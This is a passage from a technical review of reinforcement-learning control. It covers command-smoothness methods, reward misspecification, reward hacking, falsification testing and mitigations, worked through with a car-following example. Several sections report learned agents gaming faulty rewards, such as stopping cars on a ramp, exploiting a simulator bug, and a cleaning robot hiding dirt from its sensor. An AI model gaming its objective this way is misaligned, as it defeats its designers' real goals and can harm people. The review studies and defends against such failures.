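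Filtering the commands after training is risky for the same reason, because most filters delay the signal. Mysore and colleagues took filters tuned for a classical controller and added them to a well-trained network. A median filter and a moving average caused slight overshoot and oscillation, while a finite impulse response filter caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place worked on some simple tasks when the network also received past states, but it did not work on their drone.

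### A reward with no price on changing the command

Suppose the car has settled and its policy alternates between commands of +1 and −1 m/s² every 0.1 s. Ignoring the actuator lag, the car's speed rises and falls by 0.1 m/s. With a headway of 1 second, the gap error moves by at most about 0.1 metres, which adds roughly 0.000015 per step to the quadratic penalty. The commanded acceleration, however, changes by 2 m/s² in 0.1 s, a rate of 20 m/s³. With the 0.4 s lag, the actual acceleration swings by only about 0.12 m/s² either way and the gap error by a few millimetres. A reward for tracking alone does almost nothing to discourage this oscillation, and a velocity penalty would add little because the speed barely changes.

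The car's full reward also penalises the command and the jerk. The command term deducts 0.083 per step, but it would deduct the same for a constant command of 1 m/s². The jerk term responds to the alternation, but the lag limits the jerk to at most 2.8 m/s³, so the term deducts no more than 0.017. Both terms are squared, so they shrink quickly for smaller oscillations. When the command alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 m/s², the command term deducts less than 0.001 per step.

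### Rewards that favour extreme commands

Some rewards make extreme commands optimal. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, derive this from classical optimal control for machines whose rate of change depends linearly on the command. At each moment, the best command a, limited to between −1 and 1, maximises

b·a − c(a)

where b is the gain in future reward per unit of command and c is the cost of the command itself.

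| Cost of the command | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | +1 if b is positive, −1 if b is negative |
| Absolute value | +1 or −1 if b is larger than 1 in size, otherwise 0 |
| Square | b/2, cut off at −1 and +1 |

Without a penalty on the command, intermediate commands are never better than the extremes. A penalty on its absolute value adds a zone where the command is zero, and only a squared penalty makes the command change gradually with b. The car in Wang and colleagues' study also had sharper peaks in jerk with absolute values than with squares.

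Extreme commands don't have to oscillate. A car that is far behind may accelerate fully and then brake fully, switching only once. But when the car has to stay at its set-point, b is close to zero and changes sign with every small deviation, so a controller restricted to the two extremes has to keep switching.

Seyde and colleagues also trained policies that could choose only the highest or lowest value for each actuator. These policies generally performed about as well on simulated robots as policies with a continuous range, across four learning algorithms. The continuous policies often chose extreme values too, especially on the walking robots. The simulated bodies smooth out the switching, just as the lag does for the car, and most of the tasks had no penalty for motor use. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a controller is gentle enough for real hardware.

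### Steep policies and the critic

A network can also amplify small changes in its input. If its command changes by 20 m/s² per metre of gap error, 5 centimetres of sensor noise shifts the command by 1 m/s².

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, trace this steepness to the critic. The policy looks for the action with the highest estimated value Q, where the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero. When the state changes slightly, the peak moves, and for a single action it moves at the rate

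(change in the slope of Q per unit of state) / (curvature of Q at the peak)

The policy is steep if the critic's slope with respect to the action changes quickly between neighbouring states, or if the critic's peak is nearly flat. If that slope changes by 1 per unit of state and the curvature at the peak is 0.5, the command changes by 2 units per unit of state. If the curvature is only 0.05, the command changes by 20 units.

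Controllers that act very often may be especially prone to flat peaks, because a single command held for 0.1 s has little effect on the car's future. This could explain why Mysore and colleagues found that networks seem more likely to learn jerky behaviour when they act much faster than the machine responds.

Lee and colleagues measured the critics of TD3, a successor to DDPG, on six simulated tasks. In five of them, the critic had the curvature of a proper peak in only 14% to 47% of the cases examined. On a pendulum, the critic reversed the direction in which it pushed the action from one step to the next 25% of the time. Their remedy, PAVE, adds three penalties to the critic's training and leaves the policy's training rule unchanged. Two of the penalties discourage changes in the critic's slope between nearby or successive states, and the third keeps the peak from flattening. With PAVE,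 reversals on the pendulum fell to 2%, and the TD3 policies were the smoothest on all six tasks.

The formula assumes a peak inside the permitted range, so it does not cover policies that choose extreme commands. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

### How researchers measure smoothness

The simplest measure is the average size of the change in the command from one step to the next. It is 2 m/s² for the car alternating between +1 and −1 m/s². However, it has the same value for a steady increase as for a zigzag with steps of the same size.

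Mysore and colleagues introduced a measure based on the frequencies in the command signal. A Fourier transform splits the signal into n sine waves with frequencies f and amplitudes M, and the smoothness score is

Sm = 2 / (n·f_s) · Σ M·f

where f_s is the number of commands per second. Lower scores mean smoother control. The alternating car has a frequency of 5 Hz, so its score is 50 times that of a car whose command swings by the same amount once every 10 seconds.

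A controller that never changes its command gets a perfect score of zero, so the score means little without a measure of tracking error. The score also depends on the task and the scale of the commands, and published values can differ widely even for the same task. For example, TD3 on a pendulum scores about 0.044 in the paper that introduced the measure and 1.59 in the PAVE paper. Scores can therefore be compared reliably only within one set of experiments.

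### Penalising changes in the reward

An engineer can add a penalty for changing the command, such as

⅓·( (u − previous u) / 5 )²

where 5 m/s² is the largest possible jump for the car. Alternating between +1 and −1 now costs 0.053 per step, over 3,000 times the gap-error penalty.

The policy has to observe the previous command for a penalty on command changes to work well. A command of +1 m/s² incurs no penalty after another +1 but a penalty of 0.053 after −1. If neither the policy nor the critic receives the previous command, the critic can learn only an average of the two penalties.

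The penalty can also slow down an emergency response. Going from zero to full braking in one step incurs a penalty of 0.12, whereas spreading the change evenly over five steps incurs 0.024. With the gradual braking, a car closing at 5 m/s ends up about 1 metre nearer to the lead car. Penalising the absolute value of the change instead of its square would give both manoeuvres the same penalty and still penalise each reversal.

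Penalties on actions can also discourage exploration. Seyde and colleagues trained policies on tasks with sparse rewards, where the robot earns nothing until it has almost succeeded. With an added action cost, the continuous policies minimised that cost and never found the reward. A penalty on changes in action creates a similar incentive, since any constant command avoids it. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, penalties on the size and change of the actions made control smoother but could lower performance on the original reward, and they improved robustness only slightly.

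### A learned quadrotor controller against a classical one

*How to Train Your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) used a change penalty on a real racing drone at Boston University. The controller sets four motors so that the drone rotates at the rates its pilot requests. Neuroflight, an earlier system from the same university, already had a change penalty of up to 100 per step. Its reward also included a bonus of up to 1,000 per step for low motor output while the tracking error was small, and penalties that could reach billions for commands outside the motor limits. Neuroflight's controllers were smooth in simulation, but only one of dozens could control the real drone, and its motor signals oscillated at up to about 330 Hz.

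The new method, RE+AL, scores tracking, motor output and smoothness from 0 to 1. Like the bioreactor reward, it multiplies the scores, then takes the cube root of the product. If every motor changes by 20% of its range in one step, the smoothness score falls by 0.2, which lowers the reward as much as a tracking error of 60 degrees per second. The policy also observes its previous commands, and its training targets vary continuously like a pilot's inputs.

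All the RE+AL controllers the team trained could fly the drone. Their average tracking error was lower than that of a classical PID controller (a PI controller with an added term for the error's rate of change), and they used less current. However, the results varied between training runs, and the classical controller was tuned with a standard rule that doesn't minimise the measured quantities. RE+AL changed the reward, observations and training targets together, so the flights don't isolate the effect of the change penalty.

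Training for longer didn't help. Preliminary flights suggested that it made the motor signals noisier, which the team attributes to overfitting to the simulator.

### Smoothness terms in the policy's training loss

In the same year, the group tried a different remedy on the same drone. Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS) leaves the reward alone and changes the quantity that the policy maximises during training:

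J − λ_T·‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S·‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

Here J is the usual objective and π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, compares the actions in two successive states. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, compares the action in the current state s_t with the action in a nearby state s̄, which the algorithm creates by adding random noise to s_t.

Both CAPS terms are computed from the policy's own outputs, so they require no additional observations and the critic doesn't have to learn a new penalty. But CAPS still gives up some return to make actions smoother, and the weights on the two terms determine how much.

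The table combines the test flights from both Boston papers, which report the same values for the classical controller and Neuroflight. The ranges show the variation between training runs.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 ± 1.14 | 5.86 ± 3.10 | not reported |
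| Temporal term only | 7.82 ± 2.42 | 7.59 ± 2.24 | 1.10 ± 0.32 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 ± 6.85 | 4.59 ± 2.70 | 0.37 ± 0.22 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

The reduction in power consumption of almost 80% that CAPS became known for is relative to Neuroflight. Compared with the classical controller, CAPS reduced the current by 40% but increased the tracking error by 85%. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. RE+AL tracked much better with a slightly higher current, so its reward penalty appears to be the better compromise on this drone, although the two methods also differed in their observations and rewards.

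CAPS penalises every change equally, including useful ones. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalise the change in the change:

‖(a_t − a_{t−1}) − (a_{t+1} − a_t)‖

Grad-CAPS penalizes the difference between consecutive changes in the command. The size of this difference is 0 for the commands 0, 1, 2 and 2 for the commands 0, 1, 0, whereas the CAPS temporal term treats both sequences alike. Grad-CAPS also increases the penalty as the net movement over the two steps gets smaller, so it penalizes a zigzag most when the command returns to its starting value.

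In a task where the policy had to follow a moving point, CAPS lowered the average reward from −16.6 to −20.7 on a cosine wave and from −14.3 to −18.6 on a square wave. Grad-CAPS scored −14.2 on the cosine wave and −14.3 on the square wave. On the cosine wave, Grad-CAPS reduced the average change in the action from 0.29 to 0.17. CAPS reduced it further, to 0.09, but smoothed away part of the movement the policy was supposed to follow.

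### Aligning actions with predictions

The random neighbours in CAPS may be states that the machine never reaches. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) instead uses the machine's own behaviour to define which states are similar. In its method, ASAP, two states are similar if both could have followed from the same previous state.

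The policy network has a second output that uses the previous state to predict the action it will take next. Because of noise, the same state can lead to several next states, so the prediction approximates the average action over them. One loss term pulls the actual action towards the prediction, a second trains the prediction, and a third is the Grad-CAPS penalty.

With PPO, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% across six simulated tasks. On a one-legged hopper, the score fell from 1.709 to 0.179 and the return from 2,902 to 2,691, while a two-legged walker became smoother and performed better. In a simulated task for a Franka robot arm, the average distance between the gripper and its target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. In a cube-lifting task, the average return hardly changed, but returns varied about twice as much. Kwak and Hwang attribute this variation to reduced exploration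 in some training runs.

The benefit may depend on the learning algorithm. When Lee and colleagues used ASAP with TD3 as a comparison for PAVE, the score rose slightly on three of the six tasks, including from 1.59 to 1.97 on the pendulum. The results varied so much between runs that these increases may be due to chance, but they show no sign of the improvement seen with PPO.

### A temporal term that grows during training

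*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) keeps only the temporal term of CAPS and squares it. The method, CATS, raises the term's weight linearly from zero to its final value, so the policy can first learn the task and then learn to do it smoothly.

Ahn and colleagues show that a temporal term indirectly affects states that are not consecutive. If states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′, the term pulls the actions at u and v towards the action at s′, and therefore towards each other. Earlier researchers had assumed that the term could not protect against sensor noise, because it compares only consecutive states.

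They also prove that, for a given s′, the average squared difference between the actions at two randomly chosen predecessors is at most twice the temporal penalty. This is because the average squared difference is twice the variance of those actions, while the temporal penalty is the same variance plus the squared distance between the average action and the action at s′. The bound helps against noise only if nearby states often lead to the same next states, which the proof doesn't establish. In the experiments, CATS was about as insensitive to noise as several methods with an explicit spatial term, though not on every task.

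Across five simulated tasks with PPO and soft actor-critic, CATS reduced the smoothness score by an average of 63%. The next table shows why the gradual increase matters, using results from a simulated four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic.

| Weight of the temporal term | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 ± 675 | 2.286 |
| Half the final value throughout | 3,129 ± 556 | 0.532 |
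| Final value throughout | 2,572 ± 479 | 0.290 |
| Rising to the final value (CATS) | 4,251 ± 471 | 0.557 |

The constant weights reduced the average return, but the rising weight did not. The comparison with other methods is less fair, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these experiments but reused the CAPS and ASAP settings from the earlier ASAP work.

Policies were also tested on a real Franka arm, which had to keep its gripper near a target for one second. In simulation, plain PPO always kept the gripper within 10 cm of the target. On the real arm, it did so for 3 of 36 targets, because the oscillations grew and kept the gripper from staying in place. CAPS succeeded for 18 targets and CATS for 26. When the limit was 5 cm, however, CATS succeeded for only 6 targets and CAPS for none, so smooth commands did not make the arm precise.

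Action penalties were deliberately left out of the reward in the tests on the arm. The simulated comparisons of ASAP and CATS also compared loss terms with other loss terms or changes to the network, but not with a well-tuned penalty on changes in action. There is therefore little evidence that the newer loss terms would outperform such a penalty on a task with frequent rewards, like car following.

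### When smoothing makes tracking worse

Smoothing improves tracking when oscillation causes much of the error, as it did on the real arm. It worsens tracking when the target changes quickly or the machine must react strongly to a small error. Ahn and colleagues compared temporal and spatial terms at equal smoothness scores on the hopper and the walker. The returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but the temporal term preserved much more of the return under strong smoothing. The drone flights fit this pattern, since the spatial term alone gave by far the largest tracking error.

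A spatial term makes the policy respond less to every change in state, including the errors it needs to correct. On the 2% downhill road from the earlier example, a car whose policy has no memory and changes the command by 2 m/s² per metre of gap error settles 10 centimetres inside the safe distance. If smoothing reduces that response to 0.5 m/s² per metre, the car settles 40 centimetres inside it.

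## The gap between the reward and the engineering goal

A learned controller can violate its specification because training did not find the behaviour that earns the most reward, or because the wrong behaviour earns the most reward. Only the second fault is a specification gap. Engineers need to know which fault they have, because longer training can fix poor learning but tends to make a specification gap worse.

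### Telling a bad reward from poor learning

When a controller violates its specification, the reward is at fault if a better optimiser of the same reward would violate it more. If a better optimiser would violate it less, the learning is at fault.

The car's problems have come from both the learning and the reward. With the quadratic reward, a numerical optimiser almost eliminated the steady-state error that DDPG left, so that error came from the learning. With the exponential penalty for driving too close, the highest-scoring position could itself be closer than the safe distance. A perfectly trained car would then always break the limit, though a badly trained one might stay outside it by luck.

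In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied controllers in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and an Atari game. They defined a true reward for each environment, trained controllers on altered versions of it, and varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine altered rewards, more capable controllers earned less of the true reward.

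In the traffic task, learned controllers drove some of the cars that had to merge onto a highway. The true reward was based on commute time, and an altered reward used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway keep their speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The change in behaviour was sudden, as it was with three of the other altered rewards, so results from small networks gave little warning of it. Comparing the true and altered rewards in advance would not have helped much either, because they were strongly correlated in most cases.

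### A formal definition of reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions, such as the one used in training and the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

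J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the training reward and worsens the true one.

For the car, let J₁ be the return under the quadratic reward and J₂ be minus the number of time steps spent below the safe distance. Suppose two policies are equal except that one settles 10 centimetres too far back and the other settles 5 centimetres too close. The gap term penalises the closer car only a quarter as much, so that car has a higher J₁ even though it violates the specification for the rest of the run. Its J₂ is lower, which makes J₁ and J₂ a hackable pair.

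An example in the paper shows when a designer can safely leave details out of a reward. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the reward counts only two of the rooms, a choice of rooms that scores higher is never worth less to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. Omitting details is safe as long as together they matter less than any single detail that remains. The car's quadratic reward fails this condition because it omits the most important requirement.

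Skalse and colleagues also prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action, with the rewards as weights. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift these frequencies in many directions. If the two returns increase in even slightly different directions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal for the training reward, but for any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable pairs exist.

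The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but the car has infinitely many. The definition is also very strict. It counts a loss of any size, even if training would never move from π to π′, so a weight that is 1% off can make a reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their practical conclusions. Nearly every reward an engineer writes will be hackable in this sense, and the definition doesn't distinguish harmless cases from dangerous ones.

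### Sources of the gap

A reward may omit a requirement. One of the altered rewards in the insulin task included the patient's health risk but not the cost of treatment. As the controllers trained on this altered reward became more capable, their true reward fell.

A reward may also include every requirement but give them the wrong relative weights. Another altered traffic reward, for example, penalised lane changes too lightly, with the same result.

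Designers sometimes measure a convenient quantity instead of the one that matters, such as average speed instead of commute time. The car's penalty on command size is a similar substitute, because passengers feel the actual acceleration and jerk rather than the command.

Finally, returns are averaged over runs, while safety requirements often allow no failures. Suppose one car always settles 30 centimetres too far back, which lowers its return by 0.08 over a 600-step run under the quadratic reward. Another tracks perfectly but hits the lead car once in every 1,000 runs. With a crash penalty of 50, the crashes lower the second car's return by an average of 0.05 per run, so it has the higher average return.

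Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that wrong weights are not the worst of these faults, though the nine rewards they tested are too few to establish a rule. Four of the nine differed from the true reward only in their weights. The true reward fell in two of these cases, with larger networks in one and longer training in the other. It also fell for three of the four rewards that omitted or replaced a quantity, and for the one that measured the right quantity on only part of the road.

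Some exploits come from the simulator rather than the reward. In the Atari game, some controllers found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could collect the survival reward indefinitely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates such loopholes from flaws in the reward, although the boundary is fuzzy. It makes the distinction because the remedy is usually to fix the environment.

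### Weights as exchange rates

The weights in a reward determine how much of one thing the best policy will give up for another. Suppose the reward gives a car 1 point for every kilometre it drives at a higher speed and deducts 100 points for every collision. If the higher speed causes one extra collision every 100 kilometres, driving faster doesn't change the return. If it causes one every 200 kilometres, driving faster increases the return, and the best policy accepts the collisions. An engineer who will accept no more than one collision per million kilometres needs a penalty of 1,000,000 points.

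Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use the same idea to calculate the collision rate that a published reward would accept. They compare three trips: a car that stays parked, a car that reaches its destination, and a car that crashes halfway. They then find the share p of successful trips at which driving and staying parked have the same return G:

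G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

For a 10-kilometre trip with 1 point per kilometre and a collision penalty of 100, staying parked scores 0, completing the trip scores 10 and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. Driving and staying parked have the same average reward when there are 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 kilometres and the crashed one covers 5, so the break-even rate is one collision per 100 kilometres, as before.

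### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues list this calculation and seven others as checks. The examples in the table come from their paper and from the car.

| Check | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | A penalty for changing lanes, which also discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
| Preference order | Two runs that people and the reward rank differently | Settling 5 cm too close scores higher than settling 10 cm too far back |
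| Risk tolerance | The collision rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns | One collision per 100 km |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that raises the return | Drifting away from the set-point to earn a bonus for coming back |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores | The safe distance in the quadratic reward |
| Redundant attributes | Several terms that count the same outcome | A collision penalty together with a penalty for repair costs |
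| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until one learner behaves well | Choosing the gap weight by watching DDPG train |
| Incomplete description | An unstated discount factor, time step or rule for ending episodes | A crash penalty quoted without the discount factor that determines whether it is large enough |

Failing any check from unsafe shaping to learnable loopholes reveals a fault in the reward. The other four checks only give warnings.

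Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them in depth, usually in correspondence with the authors. They judged that 13 of the 19 rewards clearly contained shaping terms, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or for steering straight. Eight of those 13 rewards came from papers studied in depth, and none of these eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

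Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to compare a crash with staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards ranked crashing halfway through a trip above not driving at all. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but still allowed far more collisions than society accepts. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would score higher than one that stayed parked.

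These figures describe the crash rates that the rewards would allow, not how the trained cars drove. The human rates are rough because they rely on collisions reported to the police, and Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk drivers' rate by multiplying the normal rate for their age by 37. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all of the papers use it during training. If a reward includes credit for progress, discounting would usually make crashing even more favorable, because the progress comes first and the penalty later.

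A realistic collision penalty could teach an untrained policy not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting from a better policy or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Raising the penalty gradually is risky because a gradually changing reward gave worse control than a fixed one on the TCV fusion device. It also leaves a very large penalty at the end, and rare large penalties ruined the critic in the pendulum and robot-arm experiments. A neural critic may therefore be unable to learn from the penalty that the specification requires, which is a reason to enforce the limit outside the reward.

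*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same faults three years later. Most of the driving rewards it reviewed added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no weights to give safety priority. Nine publications left out comfort entirely. Two others penalised hard braking, and that penalty can conflict with safety, as it does in the car's first reward. Many rewards deducted the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. None adapted to the driving context, such as weather or the type of road.

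Instead of weights, Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, which rank rules by priority. A planner then compares manoeuvres by the most important rule they break, so greater comfort cannot offset a collision. They also call for automatic validation of rewards, because the only validation framework they found was a manual list by Knox and colleagues, and some of its checks are impractical in complex traffic.

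The check on preference order is the easiest to automate. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of runs with those implied by a reward. The metric is reliable only if the stated preferences are accurate. For the car, an engineer would have to notice a difference of a few centimetres in the gap to rank two runs correctly.

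### Searching for violations

Testing a controller by its return repeats any mistake in the reward. Testing it directly against the specification avoids this, but random tests may miss the rare situations in which it fails. Falsification deliberately searches for those situations.

The engineer first writes the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always" and "until". A robustness value then measures how close a run came to a violation. For the rule that the gap must always be at least the safe distance, it is

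robustness = smallest value of (gap − safe distance) during the run

A robustness of 3 metres means the car never came closer than 3 metres to the limit, and a negative value means it broke the limit. With robustness, unlike the return, good behaviour at one moment can't offset a violation at another.

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control. Their specification was that the car must never collide with the vehicle ahead and never drive backwards. The search ran as follows:

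1. Draw a set of scenarios, each with a starting position, a starting speed and a series of accelerations for the lead car.
2. Simulate each scenario with the current policy and calculate its robustness.
3. Keep the few scenarios with the lowest robustness and draw the next set from a distribution closer to them.
4. Repeat until the distribution settles.

Every controller trained with PPO, at first without an adversary. Some then continued in normal traffic, some trained against scenarios from the falsifier, and others trained against a second neural network that controlled the lead car and received the negative of the controller's reward. Each method produced ten controllers. The table shows how often they collided in 28,037 test scenarios with recorded movements of cars on German highways and in another 28,037 with random movements.

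| Training | Braking assistant, recorded | Braking assistant, random | Cruise control, recorded | Cruise control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

The braking assistant's reward was −1 for a collision or for driving backwards, and 0 otherwise. This matches the specification almost exactly, so a gap between the two can't explain the assistant's 4.59% collision rate. Better training scenarios, supplied by falsification, nearly eliminated the collisions without any change to the reward, which means the original fault was poor learning.

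The learned adversary may have done worse because its reward stays at zero until something goes wrong, whereas the robustness value also shows which harmless scenarios came closest to a crash. This is a more likely explanation than the one Wang, Nair and Althoff give, that the adversary looked for low rewards instead of dangerous situations, because for the braking assistant these are nearly the same thing.

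For both systems, falsification raised the return only slightly but greatly reduced the number of time steps spent below the safe distance. An engineer who looked only at the return would have missed most of the improvement.

The cruise control's reward also balances the penalties for following too closely and for colliding in a questionable way. When the gap s is below the safe distance s_safe, the reward deducts 0.1·exp(−5·s/s_safe) per step of 0.04 seconds. At half the safe distance, that is 0.0082 per step, so ignoring discounting, the deductions over five seconds add up to about 1, the same as the penalty for a collision. A collision also ends the episode, so no further penalties follow. The search did not target this weakness because the formal specification contained no rule about the safe distance.

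All of these results come from a simulator with a straight lane and simplified vehicles. Even with zero collisions in 28,037 scenarios, the true collision rate for any one controller could still be as high as about one in 9,300 scenarios at the 95% confidence level. The published tests also do not include a new search for failures of the finished controllers, which would have been a harder test than recorded or random traffic.

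A controller can also satisfy a rule by avoiding every situation where it applies. A car that stays half a kilometre behind the car ahead never violates the safe-distance rule, but this gives little evidence of how it would behave when following closely. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) separately reports the reward, the share of encounters in which the traffic rules apply, and compliance in those encounters.

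Shared benchmarks would make such tests comparable across controllers. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) offers one for AI-controlled physical systems. It also cites earlier reports from ARCH-COMP, a verification competition with categories for falsification and for neural-network controllers.

### Revising the reward in rounds

When a test reveals a violation, engineers usually change the reward, train again and check the result. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, adjusting weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Outside driving, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) lists reward design among the open challenges in a field where some learned policies already run on real particle accelerators.

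A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error risks fitting it to one learning algorithm, training length or simulator. Designers often train the final controller for longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find exploits that did not appear in the trials. A reward tuned with PPO also gives PPO an unfair advantage in a later comparison with DDPG. Knox and colleagues found no research on the consequences of tuning rewards this way.

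They consider two kinds of revision legitimate. A designer can freely tune a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution, not the problem. A designer can also correct the true reward when the controller's behaviour shows that they misunderstood the task. For instance, if the car settles 5 centimetres too close, the engineer learns that the sign of the error matters and should change the reward for that reason, not because DDPG does better with another weight.

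### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now carry out the same loop. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each, keeps the best reward, and gives the model the results so that it can write improved versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs different versions of this loop under equal conditions. In one round with a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, the policy trained with the best of eight rewards succeeded in 89% of attempts, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

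The study compared six published methods and found few consistent differences between them. It also tested 30 design choices, such as how much history to show the language model, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought smaller gains. A likely reason is that most of the rewards were weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusted their coefficients, much as human designers do.

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the study's researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it did so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores on one set of robot-arm tasks (0.78), but the correlation was only 0.26 on tasks with a humanoid robot. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own hand-written reward, and the raters found all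 nine unnatural.

To test whether learning was to blame, the researchers wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These programs earned a comparable reward without any learning, so the benchmark's reward was at fault. A search that selects rewards by this score will favour ones that produce such behaviour, however good the language model is.

In another simulated task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That force would cause severe pain, but it is hard to see in a video. Some methods replace the benchmark score with a vision-language model's rating of images of the policy, but the model can miss a dangerous force because it is hard to see in the images. It could also miss that a car is following 10 centimetres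 too close, so it needs the measured gap as well as the images.

The human ratings are weak evidence because both raters were study authors and agreed less on naturalness than on completion. The scripted programs and the measured force don't depend on the raters' judgement.

Comparing rewards early in training can also be misleading. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) briefly trained copies of a partly trained policy, each with a different reward, and compared them on a common measure of success. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, the rankings were unreliable while the policy was weak. A reward that gave frequent guidance often won early comparisons, but a reward closer to the actual task won later.

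Wu and colleagues started with the guiding reward and switched to the task reward after a short warm-up. Across eight training runs, average peak success rose from 0.215 to 0.389, and success at the end of training rose from 0.022 to 0.163. With a warm-up twice as long, the figures were only 0.233 and 0.089. When a language model wrote the rewards, the best schedule depended on which set of candidates the model had produced. Results varied widely between runs, and they do not claim that one schedule suits every task. Even their best schedule lost more than half of its peak success by the end of training, so comparing peaks alone would have overstated how good the final controller was.

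### Preventing exploits during training

Some methods try to stop a learner from exploiting a faulty reward without changing the reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an algorithm that screens the experience a learner stores. If a new transition brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm trains two temporary copies of the learner, one with the transition and one without. It then estimates the return of both copies using what the learner valued before the transition. If the copy trained with the transition scores lower, the algorithm discards the transition.

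Suppose a faulty sensor gives the car a large bonus whenever it brakes violently. A copy of the controller that learns from this bonus will brake more often and follow less accurately. The copy's return is lower when estimated with the values learned from normal driving, so the bonus never enters the training data. If the estimated returns are accurate to within ε, accepting a transition can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out.

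Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks. They planted a false bonus in each control task, such as 50 points for a robot arm that held its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. TD3 learned to exploit the bonuses, but with the screening it performed about as well, averaged over ten runs, as a learner trained on the true reward.

The method needs initial data without any exploits, from which it learns what the task normally rewards. Random movements were enough in the control tasks because they rarely triggered the bonuses. The method would not help with the car's quadratic reward, which ignores the sign of the gap error in every transition. The initial data would contain the same flaw, so the method would learn to treat it as normal. It is better suited to detecting rare faults, such as a broken sensor, than a missing requirement.

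If the designer already knows the exploit, penalising it directly is simpler. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a simulated robot on a board of 25 squares earned reward for every square that a sensor did not register as dirty. Four squares contained dirt, which the robot could carry to a bin or hide under a rug. Trained on the sensor reward, the robot hid the dirt from two of the four squares and carried none to the bin.

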